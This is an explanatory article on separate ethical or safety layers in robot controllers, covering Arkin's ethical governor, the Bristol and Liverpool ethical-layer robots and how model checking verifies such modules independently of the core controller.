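# Separate Safety Modules in Robot Controllers and Why They Can Be Tested Independently

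## Robot controllers and the separate safety layer

A separate safety module is a component of a robot's software that checks what the robot is about to do. It is separate from the core controller, the software that pursues the robot's goals and proposes what to do next. Depending on its design, the module may accept a proposal, reject it, choose among several or change one. Some modules have rules that cover ethical harm, such as a breach of privacy, as well as physical harm. Alan Winfield, Dieter Vanderelst, Paul Bremner and their colleagues, who have built several robots of this kind, call such a module an ethical layer. One prominent reason for keeping the module separate is that engineers can then test it, or prove things about it, without the rest of the robot's software.

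### Three layers and a fourth

Robot controllers differ in their details, but most can be described as having three layers. *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* (Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of a household robot asked for a beer. The top layer sets the overall goal, which is to retrieve the beer from the fridge. The middle layer breaks that goal into tasks, such as moving to the fridge and opening the door. The bottom layer turns each task into motor actions, such as moving forward or raising an arm. The layers therefore range from abstract, longer-lasting goals to concrete, brief motor actions. Each layer passes its output to the one below, so at each boundary there is a proposal that the robot has not yet acted on.

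A fourth layer can intercept a proposed task at the boundary between two existing layers. Bremner and colleagues placed theirs, an ethical layer, between the task layer and the action layer. The task layer sends it the tasks under consideration, the current goal and the sensor data. The ethical layer simulates each task, compares the predicted outcomes with its rules, and passes one task down for execution. Each candidate it can evaluate this way is called a behavioural alternative.

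The choice of boundary affects what the layer can evaluate. "Open the fridge door" is a bad idea if a child is standing behind the door, but "turn the shoulder joint ten degrees" is hard to evaluate without knowing what the movement is for. In *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) wanted their layer to evaluate goals, tasks and actions. The layer contains a model of the robot's controller, so it can work out which actions a goal would lead to and evaluate the goal by those actions.

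Designers don't have to put these functions in a separate layer. Vanderelst and Winfield acknowledge that the functions could be spread across the three existing layers, and note that people probably make ethical decisions with the same mental processes they use for other decisions. They prefer a separate layer for engineering reasons, because a checker that acts just before execution can serve as a fail-safe and engineers can examine it apart from the controller. A designer who could get the same assurance another way would therefore have little reason to insist on a separate layer.

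### From the ethical governor to the ethical layer

The idea of a separate ethical checker came into robotics largely through military work. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed an "ethical governor" for armed autonomous robots. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2012) describe it in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* as a largely "bolt-on" component between the robot's controller and its actuators, the parts that move the robot or fire its weapons. The name comes from the governor on James Watt's steam engine, which kept the engine running within set bounds.

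The governor runs when the controller produces a lethal response. It first turns sensor data and other information into logical statements, for example that the robot has identified the target and that the target is close to a cultural landmark. It then checks the response against prohibitions from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, and blocks the response if it violates any of them. If the response violates none, the governor checks whether at least one rule of engagement requires lethal force, and blocks the response if none does. A response that passes both checks goes to a further stage, which searches for the combination of weapon, targeting pattern and release position that is likely to succeed with the least collateral damage.

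Arkin and colleagues also state the requirement formally. Let *P* be the set of all responses the robot could make, and let *U* be its subset of unethical lethal responses. The governor must ensure that the response ρ reaching the actuators is never in *U*. If the controller proposes a response in *U*, the governor replaces it with either the null response, meaning the robot does not carry out the lethal act, or an acceptable alternative. It then notifies the planning part of the controller, so that the robot can replan, and warns the human operator.

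Arkin's group built a prototype in simulation. The design assumes that the robot can tell legitimate targets from everyone else, which Arkin and colleagues conceded was beyond the state of the art in most situations. They expected the design to carry over to homes and hospitals. Arkin later told Robohub, a robotics news site, that his group had developed an "intervening" version of the governor for health care.

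The next steps came from the Bristol Robotics Laboratory and the University of Liverpool. *Towards an ethical robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) described a robot that could sometimes compromise its own safety to keep another agent from harm. A component called the consequence engine simulated the available actions, predicted how each would affect the robot and others nearby, and used those predictions to choose among the actions. The experiments used small, fairly simple robots called e-pucks, some of which stood in for people. In *On internal models part 2 ethical robot*, Winfield (2014) called the result "minimally ethical" and said the group did not claim the robot was ethical in a sense that an ethicist might accept.

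That robot did not yet have a cleanly separate module. Its software gave every action one score, a weighted sum of progress towards the robot's goal, danger to the robot and danger to the "humans". An engineer who changes the weight on reaching the goal may therefore also change how much danger to a person the robot will allow. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) noted that the ethical reasoning was tightly coupled to ordinary action selection, and set out to separate them so that they could verify the consequence engine. Vanderelst and Winfield then moved the ethical layer to NAO robots, which are small humanoids. The 2019 work by Bremner and colleagues combined these approaches, with an ethical layer on a real robot and a formal proof about the part of the layer that makes the decisions.

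### Rejecting a bad proposal and supplying a better one

A moderator is a safety module that can only accept, reject or rank the alternatives it receives. Robohub's *Ethical robots some technical and ethical challenges* describes such an arrangement. The robot generates possible next actions, tests them in its internal model and inhibits the unsafe ones, and the controller then chooses among the rest in its usual way. This is often enough for a rule like "do not injure anyone", because a robot can usually comply by standing still.

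Some duties require a robot to act, not just to refrain from certain actions. For example, the first of Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics forbids a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm through inaction. The Bristol group used it as a test code while acknowledging its shortcomings.

A robot might be going to the fridge for a beer while a person walks towards an open hole in the floor that they have not seen. The robot cannot call out, so it can stop the person only by stepping into their path. Its core controller is working on fetching the beer, so it proposes two tasks, continuing to the fridge or waiting, neither of which would help the person.

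Dennis and colleagues report a simple rule from the 2014 work for how a moderator chooses among actions. The rule gives each outcome a score for each party: 0 if that party is safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for a fall into the hole. If the person is equally safe under every available action, the module returns the actions that are safe by default. Otherwise it returns the action that leaves the person least unsafe. In the fridge example, the person scores 10 whether the robot carries on or waits. Because the scores are equal, the module returns the default actions, as it would in an ordinary situation, and the robot may go and get the beer. If the robot can also step into the path, which at worst ends in a collision, that action scores 4 for the person and the module selects it.

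The module applies its rule correctly in both cases. Whether the person falls depends on whether the third alternative is on the list. Bremner and colleagues conclude that an ethical layer should be proactive, meaning that it should be able to generate new alternatives when the ones it receives are unsatisfactory. Their own layer includes a planner for this purpose. The other way to add the third alternative is to change the core controller so that it proposes far more alternatives than its goals require, which is how the 2014 robot worked.

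Arkin's governor falls between the two types. It can replace a proposed response with a better one, and its search over weapons and positions produces options the controller did not propose. But it does this only after the controller has proposed something lethal. Even the rules called "obligations" only add a condition for permission and do not prompt the robot to act. In the fridge example, a governor like this would do nothing, because neither going to the fridge nor waiting is the kind of act it screens.

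### Testing, formal verification and model checking

Testing means running a system in selected situations and observing what happens. Dennis and colleagues report that in the 2014 experiments, when one "human" headed for the hole, the robot diverted it every time. With two, the robot rescued at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%, and the outcome depended on noise and on which "human" moved first. These results from physical machines are informative, but they describe only the runs that took place. A fault could still appear from a starting position that nobody tried.

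Formal verification uses a proof instead of a sample of runs. The engineer writes a property φ in formal logic and proves that a formal description of the system satisfies it. In the deductive approach, the engineer describes the system as a logical formula ψ and derives "ψ implies φ" step by step. The algorithmic approach starts from a model *M* that defines every possible execution, and the task is to show that φ is true of *M*, written *M* ⊨ φ.

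The usual algorithmic approach is model checking, in which a program searches every reachable state of the model for a violation of the property. If it finds one, it can report a counterexample, the sequence of steps that led to the violation. If it finds none, the property holds for the whole model. Bremner and colleagues describe their use of model checking as "a kind of exhaustive testing". Their checker runs the decision-making software with one set of inputs, backtracks, and tries a different set until it has covered every combination.

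For example, a module that chooses between two tasks might receive two inputs. The first is whether the person is close to danger, and the second is which task would leave the person in more danger (the first, the second, or neither). That makes 2 × 3 = 6 combinations. A model checker would run the module on all six and look for any case in which it picks the task that leaves the person in more danger. Real modules have many more inputs, and each one multiplies the number of combinations. Model checking also needs a finite number of states, or at least a way to reduce the problem to a finite number. This is partly why Bremner and colleagues dropped the single numerical score that earlier Bristol robots used, since arbitrary numbers tend to make the number of states infinite or very large.

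Nallur (2020), in the survey *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, considers the Vanderelst and Winfield robot extremely fragile, because a small slip in the code that scores outcomes could reverse the robot's priorities, and holds that only expensive and careful experiments can give reassurance. The worry about fragility seems right, but the claim that only experiments can reassure seems too strong for this fault. If the model matched the code, a model checker would expose a reversed priority as soon as it reached an input on which the reversal made a difference. Nallur also objects that the model checking in an earlier study on autonomous aircraft assumed a single context that the designers had foreseen. This objection is stronger, because a proof covers only the stated property and the model, and not anything the designers left out of the model.

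### The two claims

Bremner and colleagues write that an ethical layer's functionality can be "verified independently of the rest of the robot controller", which they call a key advantage of the design. Vanderelst and Winfield had said much the same two years earlier, when they wrote that engineers could scrutinise a separate ethical layer independently of the controller's operation and could formally verify the behaviour it enforces or prohibits. In both papers, "independently" means that one can show the module meets its specification without running or modelling the core controller, not that an outside body does the checking.

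Bremner and colleagues' second claim is that a designer who modifies the core controller to propose every possible move gives up the advantage of having the layer as "an independently testable system". This claim is about testing rather than verifying, and the difference matters because a proof about the module's choices might still hold after the change, even if the robot's protective behaviour could no longer be tested without the core controller. In the fridge example, the module would still pick the step into the path whenever that step was on the list. But the code that puts it there would now belong to the core controller, so anyone who wanted to know whether the robot would save the person would have to examine that code as well.

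## Why the module can be verified without the rest of the controller

Engineers can verify a safety module on its own because its job is narrow. Each time the robot has a decision to make, the module receives a set of behavioural alternatives, *X*, and data about the situation, *s*, and returns one member of *X*. In the ethical layer that Bremner and colleagues built, *X* contains the proposed tasks, and *s* contains the sensor data and the current goal. If the proof concerns only the part that makes the choice, *s* also contains the outcome that a simulation predicts for each task.

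### The choice property

Write *f*(*X*, *s*) for the alternative that the module returns. The main thing to prove about the module is the choice property:

For every *X* and *s* that meet the assumptions, *f*(*X*, *s*) is a member of *X*, and no member of *X* ranks above it.

The module's rules determine the ranking. For example, the 2014 robot's scoring rule ranks a task that ends in a collision with the person above one that lets the person fall into the hole.

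The core controller does not appear in this statement. At this boundary, any core controller can only hand over some set *X*, and the property already covers that set, whether the core planned carefully or picked tasks at random. A proof of the choice property therefore holds for every core controller that could be attached to the module, including those not yet written.

This holds even though the module's choice affects where the robot goes, and therefore what its sensors detect and what the core proposes next. The next decision is just another pair of *X* and *s*, which the property also covers. A module with a memory needs a stronger proof that covers every state the memory could be in, but that proof doesn't involve the core either.

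The later work on ethical layers follows a method from *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013), so the model checker tries every combination of inputs. Some combinations would never occur in a real robot, but a successful proof is still valid because a property that holds for all inputs also holds for the ones that do occur. The checker can, however, raise a false alarm by reporting a violation for an input that is impossible in practice. The engineer then has to add an assumption that excludes the input, and someone has to show that the assumption is true.

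### Conditions on the rest of the robot

The proof holds for a working robot only if the rest of the robot meets certain conditions. The first is a defined interface. The engineer has to know every input the module can receive, so that the checker can cover them all. If a new core controller sends an empty list or a kind of task the module can't evaluate, the proof doesn't apply to that decision.

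A defined interface is hard to add after the code is written. Bremner and colleagues learned from the earlier attempt to verify the 2014 robot that it is difficult to extract an accurate model of ethical code tightly embedded in a larger program. For their own robot, they wrote the decision code with a library that encourages a cleaner separation from the surrounding program, and automated the translation of that code into the model checker's input.

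Every motor command must also pass through the module. The choice property describes what the module returns, which protects people only if the robot acts on it. If the core controller can also send commands directly to the action layer, the module could choose correctly every time while the robot does something else. Checking the module alone would not reveal this bypass, so engineers have to rule it out by examining how the parts connect.

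Finally, the assumptions must hold, including those about the ranking. If task A ranks above task B, B above C, and C above A, then no task is best and the module has nothing to return. Bremner and colleagues had to exclude such cycles to prove that their module always selects a task, and they gave informal proofs that real distances would not produce cycles. Assumptions about sensors and predictions are harder to guarantee.

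Computer scientists call this kind of argument assume-guarantee reasoning. The engineer proves that a component has a certain property as long as its surroundings meet a stated assumption, and then establishes the assumption separately. The engineer can therefore ignore how the core controller works, but must still account for what it can send and which parts of the robot it can reach.

### How much work separation saves

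Suppose, for illustration, that a core controller has a million possible states and a safety module has a thousand. A model checker that examines the two together may face up to 1,000,000 × 1,000 = 1 billion joint states. Some of these may be unreachable, but the checker has to explore the combined system to find that out. If the module can receive 200 different inputs, checking it alone involves at most 1,000 × 200 = 200,000 combinations of state and input, which is 5,000 times fewer than 1 billion.

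Separation helps a model checker only when the module is small and the interface is narrow. If this module could receive a million different inputs instead of 200, there would again be a billion combinations to check.

Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013), in *Verifying autonomous systems*, explain why the interface can often be narrow. High-level decisions usually depend on whether a sensor reading has crossed a threshold rather than on its exact value. Another part of the robot can report whether it has, which reduces a distance with thousands of possible values to a single yes-or-no input. Even so, the largest checks by Bremner and colleagues each took around three days.

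Leaving out the rest of the robot also makes the assumptions easier to see. A model of the whole system has to include a simplified version of the physical world. Dennis and colleagues (2013) point out that these simplifications end up deep inside the model, where users and even the modellers may not notice them. A proof about the module alone leaves the world out, so any claim about the world has to be stated as an explicit premise. This seems at least as valuable as the smaller search, because people can then challenge the premise.

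### Changing the core controller

Robot software changes often, so a proof is much more useful if it remains valid after updates. Because the choice property holds for every core controller, an engineer can replace the core and keep the proof, provided the conditions above still hold. Under the 2013 method, a change to the decision-making program requires running the model checker again, but a better understanding of the environment only requires revising the deductions that use it.

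Verification results are much harder to reuse when one model covers the whole system. One common model of this kind is the hybrid automaton, which has a set of modes, each with its own equations for how quantities such as speed and position change. Checking one mode requires knowing the range of values with which the system can enter it, which depends on the modes that came before. A change in one place can therefore alter the ranges everywhere else. Dennis and colleagues conclude that engineers must often treat such a system as a unit, which limits how much they can reuse after a change.

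After replacing the core, engineers have to confirm that the new one sends inputs of the expected form and has not added another route to the motors. They also need to test whether the robot still does its ordinary job. The new core may propose different alternatives, so earlier evidence that the list usually contains a good one no longer applies.

The module's predictions may also need checking when the controller changes. In the robot that Bremner and colleagues built, they depend on a model of the robot's own controller, which assumes that the robot takes the shortest path and stops within half a metre of a person or a dangerous obstacle. If an update replaced the path planner with one that takes wider detours, the simulation could predict that the robot would reach a person in time when it would actually arrive too late. The proof that the module picks the best task according to its predictions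 would still hold, but the predictions would be wrong. The claim that the layer "works with any core controller" is therefore guaranteed only for its decision rule.

### Right reasons and right outcomes

Bremner and colleagues write that in an unpredictable world one can only show that the robot's actions "are taken for the right reasons". The method's developers accept that it doesn't show that the robot will do the right thing. The usual safety property is that nothing bad ever happens. The 2013 method replaces it with the property that the decision-making program never *believes* that something bad happens, where a belief is information the program stores about the world. In practice, the engineer proves that the program never chooses an option that its own information marks as unsafe.

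Fisher and colleagues illustrate the difference with a robot that searches collapsed buildings for survivors. They proved that whenever the robot believes it can leave an area, it also believes either that it has found someone or that the area is empty. The sensors might miss a survivor under the rubble, and the property would still hold when the robot left. Assuming that the sensors detect people accurately and the motors work, one can prove the stronger property that the robot either finds the person or the area really is empty. This stronger result depends mostly on the assumption about the sensors, which needs separate evidence.

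A proof about decisions can still be useful. Fisher and colleagues tried to prove that a satellite's control program would always return it to its planned path. The attempt failed and exposed several bugs, including one in which a new instruction arriving at the wrong moment could make the satellite try to move to two places at once. Better sensors would not have fixed this bug, because the fault was in the decision-making.

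They defend the limit partly because nobody has an exact model of the world, and partly by comparison with people. When regulators certify an aircraft, they usually assume that a pilot with the right information will try to keep it safe. With a program, engineers can check this instead of assuming it. The comparison is reasonable for judging whether a robot knowingly chose a dangerous action. It helps less with estimating how often the robot will hurt someone, because a robot with poor information can cause a great deal of harm without choosing an action it has marked as harmful.

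Saying that a module acts for the "right reasons" also assumes that its ranking is right. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) treat the properties an ethical system should have as an open question, since some dilemmas have no agreed solution. They also doubt that asking the people affected for their values would guarantee a correct system. Someone therefore still has to justify the ranking, even if a proof shows that the module follows it perfectly.

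### The availability property

The choice property compares the returned alternative only with the other members of *X*. If every member of *X* is harmful, a module can return a harmful one and still satisfy the property. If the core controller proposes only one task, a module that must return a member of *X* satisfies the property by returning that task. The proof holds for every core controller, which is its strength but also its weakness, because this includes controllers that never propose anything helpful.

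In 2015, Dennis and colleagues proved that if their module selects an action that it predicts will end with the human in the hole, then it predicts the same result for all the other actions. That is the behaviour one would want from the module, but the proof does not rule out a possible rescue that was missing from the module's list of actions. In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) carefully qualify a similar result, stating that their program chooses "the most ethical available plan" to the best of its beliefs.

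To rule out the bad case, one needs a second property. Let *w* be the situation the robot is in, let *E*(*w*) be the set of acceptable things the robot could do in it, and let *C*(*w*) be the set of alternatives that the core controller proposes. The availability property is:

For every situation *w*, if *E*(*w*) is not empty, then *C*(*w*) contains at least one member of *E*(*w*).

Together, the availability and choice properties guarantee that the module returns an acceptable alternative if one exists, provided its ranking places every acceptable alternative above every unacceptable one. If an acceptable alternative exists, availability ensures that at least one is on the list. If the module returned something unacceptable, that listed alternative would rank above it, which the choice property forbids.

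This argument needs both properties, but the proof of the choice property establishes only that one. Availability is defined in terms of the core controller, *C*, so proving it requires knowing something about what the core proposes. In the fridge example, *C*(*w*) and *E*(*w*) share no members because the core never proposes stepping into the person's path.

If the robot can always satisfy a rule by standing still, a designer can easily ensure availability by adding "stop" to every list. This does not work for rules that require the robot to act.

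Availability only helps when an acceptable option exists. In the same 2015 work, Dennis and colleagues also checked a small simulated world in which the robot could consider moving to any square of a grid. They could not prove that the "humans" never fell into the hole, because in several positions the hole lay between the robot and the person. The robot could not get across in one straight move, so none of the moves it could consider would have worked.

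### Shutdown systems in nuclear power plants

Engineers separated safety from control long before anyone built an ethical robot. *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity* (Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum, 2012) describes the practice in nuclear power. It reports that Canadian regulations require a plant's safety systems to be completely separate from its control systems, and as isolated as possible from each other if there is more than one. Other countries have similar rules but differ in how strictly they enforce them.

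A nuclear reactor's control system continually adjusts the reaction to get as much power as possible within safe limits. The shutdown system compares measurements such as temperature, pressure and coolant flow with fixed limits, and shuts the reactor down if a measurement crosses its limit. Once a shutdown starts, it normally has to run to completion, which keeps the logic simple. At the Darlington plant in Ontario, the shutdown systems had about 30,000 to 40,000 lines of code, while the control system had more than 500,000.

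Wassyng and colleagues argue that the difference in effort is larger than these figures suggest. The number of states to search tends to grow exponentially with the size of a program. Each added yes-or-no variable can double it, so ten can multiply it by 1,024. Engineers can therefore analyze a small shutdown system with mathematical methods that they could not apply to the control system or to the two combined.

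Wassyng and colleagues distinguish separating safety from control from ordinary modular programming, which divides a system into parts that communicate with each other. Each part is simpler, but the complexity reappears in the interactions, which they call the "conservation of complexity". Separating safety from control avoids this problem only because the two parts interact very little or not at all. For the same reason, they favour physical separation. Software on two unconnected machines cannot interact through a hidden link, whereas two programs on one machine might, and showing that they don't takes much more work. Physical separation also makes it easier to show that a later change to the control system has not affected the safety functions.

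Wassyng and colleagues present the conservation of complexity as a conjecture, and they acknowledge that nobody has a good way to measure that kind of complexity. They are also arguing for a position in response to manufacturers who want to relax the rules and save money by combining systems. But a smaller system is easier to verify whether or not the conjecture is true, and the Darlington figures show that a safety system can be a small fraction of the whole.

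Shutdown systems are a weaker precedent for a robot's safety module than they might seem. A shutdown system takes its own measurements and acts without waiting for proposals from the control system. It also has one response that engineers treat as safe, so availability is hardly an issue. An ethical layer, however, exchanges information with the core controller at every decision, and stopping can cause harm, as in the fridge example, where it lets the person fall. The closer parallel is probably another of their examples, the kernel of an operating system, which is a small trusted core that the rest of the system uses through a limited interface. The kernel can't be completely separated from the rest of the system, but verification is feasible because both the kernel and its interface are small.

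### The whole-system objection

Many safety engineers would object to verifying the module on its own, because they see safety as a property of the whole system. The standard source for this view is Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *System safety engineering* (2014), a discussion of her work, quotes her description of safety as "a system property, not a component property". She told Control, a magazine for automation engineers, that accidents increasingly happen without any failure, because of problems in the design and in how the components interact. DNV, a company that assesses technical risk, applies the same idea to verification in *Safety assurance of complex systems Part 1*, which holds that engineers cannot determine safety by investigating components outside the system they belong to.

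The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, shows why this matters for reuse. Some of its software came from an earlier machine, the Therac-20, where the same faults had injured no one because independent hardware interlocks prevented overdoses. The Therac-25 relied on software instead, so the Therac-20's clean record was not evidence that the newer machine was safe. The case also supports using separate safety devices, since the interlocks had protected the Therac-20's patients.

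In the fridge example, the person falls even though every component has met its specification, which is the kind of accident Leveson describes. The objection is therefore correct that proving the choice property does not prove that the robot is safe.

Fisher and colleagues propose a different kind of evidence for each part of an autonomous system: formal proof for the high-level decisions, mathematical analysis and simulation for the continuous control, and real-world tests for the hardware. A proof about the module removes one possible cause of accidents, that the module chooses badly given the options and information it has. It is not meant to prove that the whole robot is safe. Testers who trust the proof and its assumptions can spend less time looking for bad choices by the module and more time checking the list of options it receives, the sensors and the interactions between parts. How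 much testing this saves is an open question, and it probably varies a great deal between robots.

Proofs about components can also contribute to conclusions about the whole. Fisher and colleagues give the example of a search robot that finds a trapped person and a second robot that lifts the rubble. They checked the lifting robot by itself and proved that, after a message from the searcher, it eventually believes that the person is free. The proof assumes that whenever the lifter sets out to free someone, it eventually believes that the rubble is clear. A conclusion about both robots also needs a premise about communication, such as that messages between them arrive. Leveson's objection applies most strongly to such premises because they describe interactions. If engineers overlook one, the conclusion about the whole system can be false even though the component proofs are valid. The assembled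 robot therefore still needs testing even when the proof about its safety module is sound.

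## Two model-checking studies of an ethical module

Researchers at Liverpool and Bristol have tested the case for separate verification on two versions of their robots. In 2015 Dennis and colleagues checked a consequence engine twice, once inside a complete simulated robot and once alone, so the results can be compared directly. In 2019 Bremner and colleagues checked the decision-making part of an ethical layer that also ran on a physical robot. Newer projects have since taken up some of the problems these studies left open.

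### Rebuilding the consequence engine

The 2014 robot's consequence engine was part of a Python program, but the researchers' model checker, Agent Java Pathfinder, works on Java programs. Dennis and colleagues therefore rewrote the engine in Java, along with a simple robot and a simulated world to test it in. They built this prototype in less than a week.

The engine first simulates each action the robot could take now and labels it with the predicted outcomes, such as "human falls into the hole" or "robot collides". It then filters the actions by going through a list of the parties who could be harmed, in order of priority. In this study, humans came before the robot.

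Each outcome has a severity score. For a party *h* and an action *a*, let *S*(*h*, *a*) be the sum of the scores of all the outcomes that *a* has for *h*. The filter for *h* keeps the actions with the lowest sum:

*F*(*h*, *A*) = { *a* in *A* : *S*(*h*, *a*) ≤ *S*(*h*, *b*) for every *b* in *A* }

The engine applies the filter for humans to the full list of actions, then applies the filter for the robot to whatever is left.

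Suppose a person is walking towards the hole, and the robot uses the 2014 rule's scores of 4 for a collision and 10 for a fall. The robot can continue to the fridge (10 for the person, 0 for the robot), step into the person's path (4 for each), or block the person by moving to a spot where the robot will fall in (4 for the person, at least 10 for the robot). The filter for humans removes the first action because 10 is more than 4. The filter for the robot then removes the third, which leaves stepping into the path.

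If several actions pass both filters, the robot's ordinary action selection picks the one that brings it closest to its goal. Progress towards the goal therefore matters only among actions that are equally good for everyone on the list. The 2014 robot used a single weighted score, which gave the same priorities only if its designers chose suitable weights.

### The complete robot on a grid

The simulated world was a grid of 5 by 5 squares with a hole in the centre. The robot and two "humans" started in a column along one side. At each step, the robot could move to any square in a straight line, and each human had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. The grid kept the number of states finite, as model checking requires.

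The checker confirmed that the robot always reached its target. It could not confirm that no human ever fell into the hole, but Dennis and colleagues did prove that if the robot believes that a human is in danger and that it has a safe path to them, it never comes to believe that this human has fallen in.

They proved this for both humans, which they had not necessarily expected, since the robot cannot rescue two people who approach the hole at the same moment. But whenever that happened in the model, the hole blocked every safe path from the robot to the second human, so the property did not apply.

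Dennis and colleagues then exported the model to PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities. One human never fell into the hole, and the other fell with probability 0.71875.

This probability depends heavily on the robot's action selection, which is outside the consequence engine, so an engineer could change the probability without changing the engine. At the start neither human had moved, so the robot could not yet tell that they were in danger. Its action selection sent it to the far corner, the closest it could safely get to its goal in one move. This put the hole between the robot and the second human. Dennis and colleagues note that the outcome would have been different if the robot had chosen at random from a wider set of safe squares.

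The engine also evaluates only one action ahead, so it cannot detect that an action may lead to a situation in which every remaining option is unethical. Dennis and colleagues list this as a limitation. The move to the corner seems to be an example. It harmed nobody when the robot made it, but it put the second human out of reach.

Humans are safe more often in the model than in the 2014 experiments with physical robots. At least one human is always safe in the model, compared with about 58% of experimental runs, and both are safe about 28% of the time, compared with 9%. Dennis and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the crude simulation, in which the robot could reach any square in a single step. The humans also moved at random in the model, but headed steadily for the hole in the experiments. The figure of 0.71875 is therefore exact for the simplified world, but it does not estimate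 how often the real robot would fail.

### The engine on its own

For the other check, Dennis and colleagues removed the grid and the robot's goal. They gave the engine four abstract actions, defined only by their predicted outcomes. Each action could have any combination of four outcomes: the human falls into the hole, the robot falls into the hole, the human is in a collision, and the robot is in a collision. Each action therefore had 2⁴ = 16 possible combinations of outcomes, and the checker explored all 16⁴ = 65,536 possibilities for the four actions together.

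This time the proofs succeeded. They showed that the engine selects an action it predicts will make a human fall only if it predicts a fall for every action. It selects an action it predicts will end with the robot in the hole only if every other action would do the same, put the human in the hole or involve the human in a collision. Dennis and colleagues proved similar results for the other outcomes, confirming that the engine followed the priorities they had intended.

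The engine's code was the same in both checks, except for an extension that stored its predictions and selections as beliefs, because properties in the tool are written in terms of beliefs. The checks differed mainly in the properties they tested. Whether a human falls depends on where everyone starts, where the hole is and how the robot chooses among safe moves. But how the selected action compares with the other three depends only on the predictions and the engine, so that result holds in any world where the predictions take this form.

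The engine is meant to add up the harm to several people so that it minimises the number hurt, but even in this check an action could involve at most one human fall and one human collision. With the 2014 scores, three collisions add up to 12 and one fall scores 10, so the engine would let one person fall into the hole to spare three others a collision. The first of the two results above would then no longer hold. To cover groups of people, an engineer would need to run the checker again with more outcomes for each action, and probably choose different scores.

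Dennis and colleagues also acknowledge that a strict order of parties is too simple for many situations. For example, it might be acceptable for a robot to move slightly too close to a person if that saves the robot from destruction. Their engine cannot express this, because it ranks any harm to a human as worse than any harm to the robot.

### A decision module made of rules

Bremner and colleagues wrote their decision module in the belief-desire-intention (BDI) style, which draws on the work of the philosopher Michael Bratman. A BDI program can store beliefs, desires (long-term goals) and intentions (goals it is actively pursuing). Each of its rules has a guard, which is a condition on the stored beliefs and goals, and a body, which the program runs if the guard is true. The decision module uses only beliefs and rules, because it has no goals of its own.

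For each decision, the module stores one belief for every available task. It compares every task with every other and selects the one that beats all the rest. To compare two tasks, it goes through these criteria in order and stops at the first one that separates them:

1. How far the task leaves the human from danger, for Asimov's first law.
2. How close the task brings the robot to an objective that a human has ordered, for the second law.
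3. How far the task leaves the robot from danger, for the third law.
4. A tie-breaker. If the human is close to danger, the module prefers the shorter walk, because the robot might fall over on the way. Otherwise it prefers the task that gives the robot more time to wait at the meeting point before the human arrives, which leaves more room for errors in the predicted paths.

The first three criteria have thresholds. In most of the trials, the threshold for danger was 1.5 metres. If one task leaves the human 1.8 metres from danger and another leaves them 2.5 metres away, both meet the threshold, and the module moves on to the next criterion. If the distances are 1.2 and 1.8 metres, the module ranks the second task higher. If they are 1.2 and 0.7 metres, neither meets the threshold, and the module ranks the first higher because it leaves the human farther from danger.

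The thresholds stop small changes in the sensor readings from having a large effect on what the robot does. They are also part of the robot's ethics because, as Bremner and colleagues point out, a high threshold for the robot's own danger could make it more inclined to protect itself.

### Why a third task took days

The model checker supplies the module with comparisons between tasks rather than distances. For each pair of tasks and each of the first three criteria, the result is that the first task is better, the second is better, or neither is. For walking distance and waiting time, one task is always better, because the team assumed that exact ties do not occur. The checker also tests each case with and without the belief that the human is close to danger.

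With two tasks, this gives at most 2 × 3³ × 2² = 216 combinations of inputs. The model had more states, 1,192, because the program can pass through several for each combination. Checking each property took less than a minute on a desktop computer.

Three tasks make three pairs to compare. Each pair has 3³ × 2² = 108 possible sets of results, so there are up to 2 × 108³ combinations, or about 2.5 million, nearly 12,000 times as many as before. Bremner and colleagues stopped this run after a week.

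Many of these combinations, such as those with cycles, are impossible in practice. Bremner and colleagues therefore added the assumption that each comparison is transitive, so if task 1 beats task 2 and task 2 beats task 3, task 1 also beats task 3. For each of the first three criteria, this leaves 19 of the 27 possible sets of results, and for each tie-breaker it leaves 6 of 8. The total falls to at most 2 × 19³ × 6², or about 494,000, which is a fifth of the earlier number. They also assumed that the overall comparison is transitive and never ranks two tasks above each other, which removes some of the remaining combinations. The checker could then finish:

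| | Two tasks, without these assumptions | Three tasks, with them |
|---|---|---|
| First law | 43 seconds | 64 hours 10 minutes |
| Second law | 48 seconds | 72 hours 33 minutes |
| Third law | 52 seconds | 76 hours 19 minutes |
| States in the model | 1,192 | 1,708,076 |

The proof that the module always selects some task took about three more days. Real distances satisfy the transitivity assumption, because the module treats all tasks that are good enough on a criterion as equal and ranks the others by distance. The assumption about exact ties is a little less safe. If two tasks tied on every criterion and were better than all the others, neither would beat the other, and the module would select nothing.

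### The formulas in the manuscript

The accepted manuscript of the 2019 paper gives each law both as a logical formula and in words, and the two versions do not always agree. The formulas use the symbol ≺, explained in the manuscript as "preferable". Below, I add the criterion in brackets, so "1 ≺ 2 (human)" means that task 1 is better than task 2 for the human's safety.

| | Printed formula, if the module selects task 1 | Formula that matches the words |
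|---|---|---|
| First law | not 1 ≺ 2 (human) | not 2 ≺ 1 (human) |
| Second law | if 2 ≺ 1 (objective), then 1 ≺ 2 (human) | the same |
| Third law | if 2 ≺ 1 (human), then 1 ≺ 2 (objective) or 1 ≺ 2 (robot) | if 2 ≺ 1 (robot), then 1 ≺ 2 (objective) or 1 ≺ 2 (human) |

The printed formula for the first law matches its explanation only if ≺ means "worse", which is how the manuscript formally defines the symbol. Otherwise, the formula would forbid the module to select a task that is safer for the human than the alternative. But the formula for the second law matches its explanation only if ≺ means "preferable". In the formula for the third law, the human's danger and the robot's danger seem to be swapped.

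These are probably errors in the manuscript, not in the verification. A module that works correctly often selects a task because it is safer for the human, so the checker would have rejected the printed formula for the first law if ≺ meant "preferable". Dennis and Fisher restated the study in 2024 with ≺ as "preferable", and their description of the results agrees with the explanations in words. Bremner and colleagues archived the verification files at the University of Liverpool, which should show the formulas the checker used.

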